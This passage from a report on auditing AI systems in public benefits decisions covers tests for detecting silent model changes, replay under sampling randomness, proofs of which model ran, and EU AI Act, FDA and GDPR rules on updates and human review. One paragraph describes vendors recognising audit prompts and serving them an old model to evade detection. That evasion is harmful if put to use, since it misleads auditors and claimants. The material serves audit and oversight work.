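Here aᵢ is the share of refusals for claim i in March, bᵢ is the share in July, and m is the number of claims. In this case D = (0.75 + 0.75 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

The system may give different answers to the same claim on the same day, so some distance would appear even if nothing had changed. To find out how much, the auditor takes the eight answers to each claim, randomly labels four of them "March" and four "July", and recalculates D, repeatedly. If the system has not changed, its answers don't depend on the date, so the real D should be similar to a typical shuffled one.

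There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four, so the three claims allow 70 × 70 × 70 = 343,000 arrangements. Only 7,000 of them, about 2%, give a distance of 0.5 or more. An auditor who had set a limit of 5% before the test would conclude that the system's answers have changed. With more claims there are too many arrangements to count, so a computer draws a few thousand at random instead.

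The system recommended refusal eight times out of 12 on both dates, so the refusal rate alone would not have revealed the change.

Written summaries need a different measure of distance, since two summaries of the same file are rarely identical. Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate:

D = (average match between two March answers) + (average match between two July answers) − 2 × (average match between a March and a July answer)

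If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose two March summaries match at 30 positions on average, two July summaries at 32, and one summary from each month at 22. Then D = 30 + 32 − 44 = 18. The auditor shuffles the labels as before to see whether 18 is unusual.

Gao and colleagues checked the method on models they had altered. They used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt. For the median alteration, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. When they replaced one model with another, it detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. Quantisation to a format close to the original precision was the hardest change to detect.

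### What a test can miss

A test can detect a change only if the change affects the inputs in the test. If none of the test claims involves self-employment, a new hidden instruction about irregular income could alter hundreds of real decisions without changing the test results. Retraining is easier to detect because it tends to affect outputs on many subjects. Gao and colleagues retrained a model on computer code and could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. A new filter or line in the instructions can affect a much narrower range of inputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore cautions that passing the test does not certify that a seller is serving the right model.

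The cheapest tests check only the first token, so they would miss it if a vendor shortened its answers at busy times but started them the same way. That could be serious for a benefits office, because the missing end of a summary might have mentioned the claimant's relapse.

A vendor could also recognise the test and answer it with the old model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) analyses this evasion, along with random substitution and withholding information that auditors could use. Established vendors would risk their reputation by doing this, but an agency can still protect itself with little effort by making its test claims look like ordinary ones and sending them through its normal casework software. Using that software also helps detect changes made by its supplier, which a test sent straight to the model's vendor would miss.

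Partial changes are harder to detect than complete ones. If a fault affects 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did at its peak, about 40 of 250 test answers will come from the faulty setup. This shrinks the distance, so the auditor needs more answers to distinguish it from chance.

An auditor who tests a system every week at a 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the system never changes. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) flagged a change only when the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A threshold this high prevents most false alarms, but many small changes go undetected.

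A real change to the model may not matter to any claimant. A system that began to write "applicant" instead of "claimant" would raise the distance between summaries without affecting a decision. The 2025 method can detect a single step of retraining on one example, but it also responds to new graphics processors or server software and cannot distinguish these from a new model. The researchers see their method as a cheap alarm that should prompt a closer investigation. For an agency, that would mean rerunning a larger set of past claims, counting how many recommendations differ, and having caseworkers review those that do.

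### Replaying a case when answers vary

Even with the right version still available, a replay may not give the original answer, because language models choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, then at temperature T it chooses that token with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model can output only two tokens, "refuse" with a score of 2 and "approve" with a score of 1. It outputs "refuse" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1.

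An auditor would therefore want to replay cases at the lowest temperature, but vendors are removing the setting. Google deprecated it in July 2026, and the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes it. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* advises customers who need consistent answers to write explicit rules into their instructions. Such rules may narrow the range of answers but do not remove the random choice. The 2026 monitoring method from Chauvin and colleagues works best at a temperature of zero, so it would be less sensitive on a model without the setting and might not work at all.

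A low temperature would not remove all the variation. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the rounding in the calculations. Successive requests may also run on different processors. These differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change which token the model chooses when two have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has proposed ways of doing the calculations that give the same result for any batch size, but only the vendor can adopt them.

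The auditor can still run the case many times to see how typical the archived output is. Suppose that output recommended refusal. If 48 of 50 replays also recommend refusal, it is what this version normally produces. If only two do, the original may have been a rare output, or something may have changed since then even though the model's name did not. The auditor can tell these explanations apart only if the agency ran some cases repeatedly when it first assessed the system and kept the results.

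A case that comes out differently in 20 of 50 runs belongs in the audit report, whatever the explanation. Two people with identical files could receive opposite recommendations on the same afternoon, and each caseworker would see only one recommendation.

### Proving which model ran

An auditor can use statistical tests to infer a change from the answers, but a vendor could instead prove which model produced each answer. One approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The vendor would first publish a short code that commits it to one set of weights. With each answer, it would then supply a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given text. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights, which vendors keep as trade secrets.

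A system called zkLLM does this, but Chauvin and colleagues reported in 2025 that it takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, and that each proof takes up about 200 kilobytes. They consider this far too much overhead for a busy commercial service. An agency could reduce this by asking for proofs on a random sample of decisions, provided the vendor did not know in advance which ones. But many hosted models are probably much larger, and their proofs would take longer.

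TOPLOC, a faster method, has the vendor save compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. A checker reruns the request and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. The checker needs the model's weights, so the method suits downloadable models better than closed ones. Both methods require the vendor's cooperation, which an agency would have to secure in its contract.

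A proof also covers only the text that reached the model. If the casework software dropped a page of the claimant's letter or added an instruction, the vendor could still prove that the correct model had processed the request, even though its text was incomplete or altered. The agency needs to keep the exact text of each request so that the auditor can compare it with the proof and the claimant's documents.

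## The EU AI Act and US medical-device rules: approving changes in advance

An agency that tests a system from outside learns of a change only after the vendor has made it. Lawmakers can instead have the vendor describe future changes before it sells the system. Under the EU's AI Act, vendors don't need a second assessment for changes they described in the first one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In both cases an auditor can compare an update with the vendor's plan. Under the AI Act, however, most vendors write and approve the plan themselves.

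### When an update needs a new assessment

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, including some in education, migration, law enforcement and access to essential public services. Many systems that help officials decide who gets benefits or visas are therefore high-risk. Before selling one, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

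Vendors usually do this assessment themselves. *Article 43*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision on assessment, gives outside assessors a role in only one category of Annex III systems, biometrics, although the Commission has the power to require outside assessment for the others later.

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the agency already using it will remain its only user. Article 3(23), as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the vendor assessed the system. Since human oversight is one of the requirements,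 an update that makes the output harder for caseworkers to check could arguably qualify, even if the model has become more accurate.

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn in use. The changes don't count as substantial modifications if the vendor determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as automatic adaptation. A fraud score that adjusts itself every night as investigators close cases would fit that description. A hosted language model that stays the same until its vendor replaces it would fall outside the exemption, so the vendor would have to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition of substantial modification.

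Those words don't specify how much detail a plan needs. One vendor might write that it will replace the language model "from time to time". Another might specify the tests that each new model must pass, the scores it must reach and the kinds of claim in the test set. Both vendors foresaw the replacement, but an auditor could check a new model only against the second vendor's plan.

The recital also sets a lower threshold, requiring a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, whereas the definition requires an actual effect. If a vendor replaces the model that summarises claims without knowing whether caseworkers will still notice missing evidence, that uncertainty could be enough under the recital. Somebody would have to show that the caseworkers had become worse at noticing it to meet the definition. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a less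 cautious vendor might wait for proof.

A vendor with a plan must still meet the requirements. If a planned update leaves caseworkers unable to interpret the output, the system no longer complies. But the vendor doesn't have to repeat the assessment that might have revealed the problem, so it may discover the problem only through monitoring.

### What vendors and deployers must do

The Act divides the continuing duties between the vendor and the agency. The table gives the main ones for an Annex III system.

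| | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained staff with enough authority (Article 26) |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
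| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Monitor the system as the instructions direct, report risks to the vendor and suspend use if necessary (Article 26) |
| Changes | Decide whether an update is a substantial modification and, if so, repeat the assessment (Article 43) | Take over the vendor's duties after making a substantial modification itself (Article 25) |

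Article 14 also requires the vendor to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It does not set a share of errors that they must catch. (Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, separately restricts decisions that involve no meaningful human review.)

The agency's monitoring depends heavily on the vendor's instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the vendor determined in advance. An auditor can therefore ask the agency for the list of planned changes without approaching the vendor. If the agency doesn't have this list, its staff can't tell a planned update from an unplanned one.

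A third company often supplies the language model inside the vendor's product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps the requirement that the vendor and its model supplier agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply, and adds fines for breaches. The provision does not mention notice of updates, but the vendor would struggle to assess a replacement model without knowing about it, so notice seems to be part of the necessary information. The agency is not a party to that agreement, so it would need its own right to see the notices.

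An agency may also count as the vendor under the Act. If its staff build a benefits tool on a general-purpose language model, the agency has given the model a high-risk purpose and must do the assessment itself.

### Whether the logs must show the version

The EU AI Act does not expressly require every log to include a version number, which would help an auditor sample each version's decisions separately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the logging rule, a high-risk system must automatically record events over its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the vendor's monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring.

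There is a good argument that the first purpose requires a version number anyway, because a log that mixes decisions from two models under one name would barely help identify a substantial modification. But a vendor could reply that it records each release in a separate change log, and Article 12 does not clearly rule this out.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database checked, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 therefore does not require a benefits system's log to name the caseworker who reviewed a decision. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance page, applies these requirements to all high-risk systems. This misreads the law, but naming the reviewer would be sensible practice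 for a benefits agency.

The technical documentation has to identify the system's version, and the vendor must keep that documentation for ten years. An auditor could match decisions to versions by date if every user moved to the new version at the same time. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is a bigger problem. If an agency refuses a claim in January and the appeal is heard in September, the agency may already have deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep logs longer.

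A log that records the model version can still omit what the human reviewer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but that many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Such a log would not show whether a caseworker had opened the file.

### Which changes count: a recruitment system

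The harder cases are changes that look routine. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses several hypothetical examples. It was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input, though they bear no responsibility for the contents. The paper argues for a narrow rule that leaves out routine updates, which would benefit all three companies because they regularly update their software.

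A retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate the changes. The retailer would then become the provider and have to assess the modified system.

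Schnurr then varies the case so that less changes each time.

Suppose the retailer leaves the system as it is but uses it for every job it advertises. Schnurr finds the law unclear when a purpose expands within one listed use, and the system here is still used for recruitment. The Act's definition of intended purpose helps somewhat because it includes the specific context and conditions of use, and ranking applicants to run the accounts department looks different from ranking applicants to stack shelves. The reviewers may also lack the knowledge to check the new rankings, since a shop manager who can spot a bad ranking of cashiers may not be able to tell whether the system has ranked accountants sensibly.

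The HR department might instead periodically retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, causing its performance to shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on such shifts, an update within those limits would probably not need a new assessment. The express exemption for learning systems may not cover such an update, because the HR department starts the retraining and the system doesn't adapt by itself. The definition's reference to planned changes seems a safer basis. Schnurr leaves the question open and asks for guidance.

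The retailer could also change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A vendor that offers a setting has presumably foreseen its use, at least within the range it tested. If the vendor tested cut-offs from 60 to 80 and the retailer chooses 30, that cut-off is arguably outside the range that the assessment covered. Lowering the cut-off may also weaken human review. If the shortlist grows from 40 candidates to 160 and the recruiter's hours stay the same, the recruiter has a quarter of the time for each candidate. The vendor may not find out about the change, because the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original vendor.

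Finally, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the system with a newer one, and the accuracy of its predictions changes significantly. According to Schnurr, the answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated this or the learning exemption applies. The exemption looks like a poor fit, since the old model didn't learn in use, so the answer would then depend on the vendor's plan. The vendor might not have chosen when the change happened. If it had promised to test every replacement first, a redirect like Google's in October 2026 would break that promise before anyone at the vendor had acted.

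For public agencies, the replaced model is probably the most important of these cases because the only change caseworkers see may be different recommendations. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including changes to the model, the surrounding system, safeguards such as filters, and human oversight. Including human oversight is useful, but the oversight arrangements stay the same when a model is replaced. A vendor could therefore go through the list, find that the same staff follow the same procedure, and conclude that oversight is unaffected. The guidance would also need to include the question of whether the old procedure still works with the new model.

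Vendors also test updates on real users through A/B tests, sending some users' requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. Schnurr finds it unclear whether an A/B test is research, which the Act partly exempts, or the deployment of a modified system. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, and the separate route for testing high-risk systems that way involves a test plan, registration and informed consent. During an A/B test, an auditor cannot tell from a decision's date which version was used. Two claimants with similar files could apply on the same morning and have different versions assess them, so each decision's record has to include the version.

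Approving changes in advance depends on an initial assessment. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, which some HR staff start using to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Nobody has assessed the assistant for recruitment, and it is unclear whether this use makes it high-risk. If caseworkers summarised claims with an assistant that had not been assessed for that task, an auditor would have no approved baseline to compare an update against. Schnurr warns that treating all such use as high-risk could turn many ordinary users into providers with a vendor's full duties.

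### A permitted update that disturbs other systems

Even an update that stays within its plan can cause problems in other systems. Schnurr's second main example is a hospital with AI systems from four vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. Before an operation, one system estimates the patient's risk of death or serious complications. An anaesthesia system uses this estimate to suggest doses. On the ward, a monitoring system uses the same estimate to raise alarms less readily for low-risk patients, so that staff don't get too many. A fourth system uses the monitoring system's results to help allocate beds and decide who can go home.

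The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of change in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification.

Suppose the old version would have rated an 80-year-old patient high-risk and the new version rates the same patient low-risk. The new rating may be a better estimate of the operation's danger. But the ward system now applies its looser threshold, which its vendor chose when the low-risk group contained fewer patients like this one, so the alarm may come later than it should. Nurses see a quiet monitor and have no reason to suspect an update to software that the hospital uses before surgery. The discharge system may then count the lack of warning signs in favor of freeing the bed.

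No vendor has broken its plan, and each could show an auditor a valid assessment. Schnurr leaves open how to apply substantial modification to such a chain and who should be responsible for it. Article 72 partly answers this by requiring vendors to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But a vendor still has to know which systems use its output, and the hospital is better placed to know that.

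The same thing could happen in a benefits agency. A data-matching tool might produce a fraud score, which another company's case-management system uses to select claims for close examination. If the first company recalibrates the score, the second company's system could select different claims. To trace this, the agency would have to keep a list of the systems that depend on each other and record the version of every system in the chain in each claim's audit trail.

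### Dates, older systems and missing guidelines

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, in force since 27 July, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not the technical standards are ready.

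The Act will generally apply to systems already in service on the relevant date only after a significant change to their design. If those systems are intended for public authorities, their vendors and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This deadline covers only systems that were already on the market, so a benefits system first launched in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. Cooley, a law firm, describes the deadline more broadly, as applying to public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

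This makes the classification of an update even more important to vendors. Suppose an agency starts using a benefits system in November 2027 and the vendor replaces its language model the following May. If the replacement is a significant design change, the high-risk requirements apply at once. Otherwise the vendor has more than two further years to comply. A recital to the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". This equivalence is awkward for older systems, because the definition of substantial modification refers to the first conformity assessment, which they may never have had.

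The European Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on substantial modification as of early December 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in May, in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, that guidance on the duties themselves would follow, and in June Schnurr still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming. The 2026 regulation sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring after sale but none for guidance on modification. Without such guidance, a vendor preparing its first assessment has to guess how broadly it may describe future updates.

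### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA has more experience approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan as part of its application to sell a device that uses AI. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the significant changes it covers without a separate authorisation for each, as Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which follows a final version from December 2024.

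Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* sets out the three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact.

In an invented example, the manufacturer of software that marks possible fractures on X-rays writes a plan to retrain it once a year with images from new types of scanner. The test protocol requires each new version to find at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed set of images and to raise false alarms on no more than 10% of the healthy ones. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer considers whether better results on the new scanners could come with worse results for children, whose bones look different, and describes how it would detect this. If a new version finds only 91% of the fractures, the manufacturer can't release it under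 the plan. Adding tumour detection would also be outside the plan and would need a new submission.

Users need to know that the device can change. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the guidance covers labelling, quality-system duties and when a change still requires a new submission. The label should tell users that the device has an authorised plan, and manufacturers should update it to describe the changes they make. US law also allows the FDA to require notice to users if the device does not work as the plan intended. These rules give doctors more information than most caseworkers receive about an updated model, although a line in a label is easy to miss. Some proposals for AI systems would require notice only when a change exceeds a set threshold.

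An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a change control plan. The software guides a user through taking ultrasound images of the heart. Its evidence included a study that tested people and software together: eight nurses without expertise in ultrasound took the images, and cardiologists judged their quality. A later version could be better at recognising a good image but give prompts that nurses find harder to follow. Another study with nurses could reveal that problem, but a test on stored images would not.

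The FDA's scheme differs from the AI Act's in who approves the plan. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague description or demand a stricter test before the manufacturer sells the device. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a benefits system decides whether its own description of future changes is good enough, and an outsider might not examine the plan until an authority investigates, perhaps years later. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice for the vendor, because it determines how much reassessment will be needed later and who must do it.

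### Whether a plan can cover the reviewers

A plan normally sets limits for the software, such as a minimum accuracy. A person who reviews the output can perform worse even when the software stays within those limits. The figures below are invented.

| Per 10,000 claims | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that the system recommends | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals that caseworkers correct | 400 | 100 |
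| Wrong refusals that reach claimants | 400 | 500 |

The new version makes a quarter fewer errors, so it would pass almost any accuracy test. But its errors are harder to spot, and caseworkers who have come to trust it correct only one in six, down from half. As a result, 25% more people wrongly lose a benefit.

Neither scheme clearly requires the vendor to look for this. The three parts of an FDA plan allow for a test with doctors or nurses, and the agency can insist on one when it reviews the plan, but they do not require one for every update. The AI Act requires vendors to meet human oversight requirements, and Article 14 can support an argument for testing reviewers again. But the article mainly concerns what the design enables people to do, so a vendor could point out that caseworkers can still read the output and override it, as before.

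Critics can also argue that broad plans defeat the purpose of the rule. If a vendor writes that it may replace the language model with "a successor of equal or better accuracy", nearly every replacement counts as a planned change and needs no new assessment under the Act. Two models can be equally accurate and still give different results in many cases, as they did in Yorke's experiment. A vendor that approves its own plan has little reason to be more specific.

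But a narrow plan can delay improvements that claimants need. Suppose a vendor finds that its system misreads handwritten dates and can fix the fault in a week. If the fix requires a new assessment that takes three months, the agency will either spend those months refusing some people because of a known error or have to stop using the system. Vendors might also save up small fixes and release them together, which would make it harder to tell which one caused a problem. For this reason, Schnurr argues that routine changes should generally stay outside the rule on substantial modification.

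The delay may be shorter than this suggests. The AI Act's concept comes from EU product law, and Schnurr notes that the Commission's 2022 guide to that law does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on parts that a modification did not affect. A vendor that corrected how its AI reads dates would not have to retest everything, but it would still have to establish what the change affected. That is difficult for a language model, because retraining it for one task can alter its answers to others.

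Small updates can also add up. If a plan allows each version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, it permits eight updates that each lose 0.9 points, for a total loss of 7.2 points. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but acknowledges the extra work. A simpler safeguard is to compare every version with the one the vendor originally assessed. The second update would then exceed the one-point limit, because the total loss would be 1.8 points.

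The tests in a plan probably matter more than its breadth. A plan could let the vendor replace its model at any time, as long as a group of caseworkers first tries each replacement on claims with planted errors and catches at least as large a share of them as with the assessed version. An urgent security fix could go out immediately, with the test to follow within two weeks. The agency would have to release staff for these tests several times a year, and the vendor would have to accept that a more accurate model might fail because people couldn't spot its mistakes.

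## European and UK data-protection law: proving that human involvement was meaningful

If caseworkers stop catching a system's mistakes after an update, the agency may have a legal problem as well as a practical one. European and UK data-protection law is stricter about decisions a computer makes alone than about those a person makes with a computer's help. An agency that relies on its caseworkers to stay under the lighter rules must be able to show that they really took part.

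### Why the presence of a person matters

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The article allows these decisions in three cases: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Public agencies will usually need the third, because a claimant who depends on a payment can hardly consent freely.

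Suppose two agencies use the same software, and it recommends refusing the same claim. In the first, a caseworker reads the file and agrees. In the second, the software sends the refusal letter by itself. Article 22 applies only to the second agency. Unless a law authorises that agency to decide this way, its refusal is unlawful, even if the claimant was not entitled to the money. The first agency may never have asked for such a law, because it has always had caseworkers.

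In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. A decision can therefore breach it even if the person affected never invokes it, so an auditor doesn't have to wait for a complaint. The court also noted that whoever controls the data must be able to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. An agency will struggle to do this if it kept no record of what its caseworkers did.

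### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It argued that the banks made the actual decisions.

The CJEU saw that this argument would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision to the applicant because it had not made one, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU relied on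 that description, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The CJEU did not examine how loan officers worked or set a percentage for "draws strongly".

The ruling suggests that auditors should calculate how often an unfavourable output leads to an unfavourable decision. In an invented example, a system recommends refusing 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and caseworkers refuse 980 of them. They also refuse 900 of the 9,000 claims that the system recommends approving. Overall, they depart from the recommendation in 920 cases, or 9.2%, which looks like independent judgment even though they refuse 98% of the claims that the system recommends refusing.

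The 98% agreement rate doesn't prove that the caseworkers were passive, since they may have examined all 1,000 files and found the system right about 980. The judgment doesn't settle what happens when the recipient of a score carefully assesses each case and nearly always agrees. Its reasoning fits less well when an agency runs its own system, because the agency can't blame a separate company for the missing explanation. It fits better when a vendor calculates the score on its own servers and keeps the method secret, which is much closer to SCHUFA's situation.

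### What the reviewers did: Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber had deactivated the accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that at least two members of a specialist team had to agree first. The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and had not given the drivers a hearing beforehand. In a ruling the same day against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated decisions.

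The court wanted evidence of how the control operated. A rule that two people must agree is, in GAO's terms, evidence of the control's design, even though it looks stronger than most agencies' review procedures. An agency with a written procedure and a list of reviewers could face the same difficulty if it could not show what those reviewers knew or considered.

In a separate case, the Dutch data-protection authority also fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or who had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision. It told Reuters that its policies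 include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*.

The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that the French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, and the fine followed six years later. An agency that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum would by then be unable to show what its reviewers did, and its vendor would probably have replaced the model several times.

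### Explaining a decision after the version has gone

Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people subject to a solely automated decision to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in its February 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient.

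The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see.

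The words "actually applied" create a problem after an update. Suppose an agency's system refuses a claim in January because it treats three months of overtime as regular income. The vendor replaces the model in March, and the claimant asks for an explanation in April. The agency removes the overtime from the file, runs it on the new model and gets another refusal. It then tells the claimant that the overtime made no difference, which is true of the new model but not of the one that assessed the claim.

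How well an agency can explain an old output depends on the system that produced it. If the system adds points for income, rent and number of children, the agency needs only the old table of points, and anyone can recalculate the score by hand. If the system was a hosted language model that the vendor has retired, the agency still has the saved instructions and output but can no longer test how different facts would have changed the result. The agency could ask the model for written reasons when it produces each output, though these may not reflect what determined the output.

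An agency could avoid much of this difficulty by testing variations of each refused claim on the day of the refusal. It might change three important facts one at a time, run each variation five times to allow for random differences, and save the results. For 300 refusals a week, that would mean 4,500 extra requests a week, a modest cost for most agencies. However, the saved variations might not include the fact that the claimant later asks about.

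The CJEU did not have to decide what happens if the version no longer exists. A court seems unlikely to accept the loss as an excuse, because the agency chose a system whose versions it couldn't keep. Although the vendor decides when to retire a version, the agency can save the evidence before then.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

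The consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK agency may generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Without the person's explicit consent, such a decision must serve a substantial public interest and must also be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Decisions about disability benefits will nearly always fall under these conditions.

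The new articles apply only to decisions made from 5 February 2026, so an audit covering that whole winter has to apply the old Article 22 to the earlier ones. The test could change again even if the software does not, because the minister can make regulations specifying whether particular cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have overridden the system but never considered doing so. Parliament used different words for ordinary agencies in the same section, which is a good reason to think that an unused override button is not meaningful involvement.

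### Three regulators' tests

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on the new wording about automated decision-making (ADM). It comes from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. Under this guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the result, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

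These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Having a person design the system or enter the data isn't enough either. Requiring human involvement in every decision would rule out most "on the loop" arrangements in which a supervisor watches for exceptions. The person has to act before the agency applies the decision, and the agency should record how they were involved.

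The draft does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, and Mondaq expected the final text that summer. The ICO later gave the date as winter 2026 in *Technology*, its list of planned guidance, and on 13 November it still called the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. The previous version remains available until the final one is published. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027.

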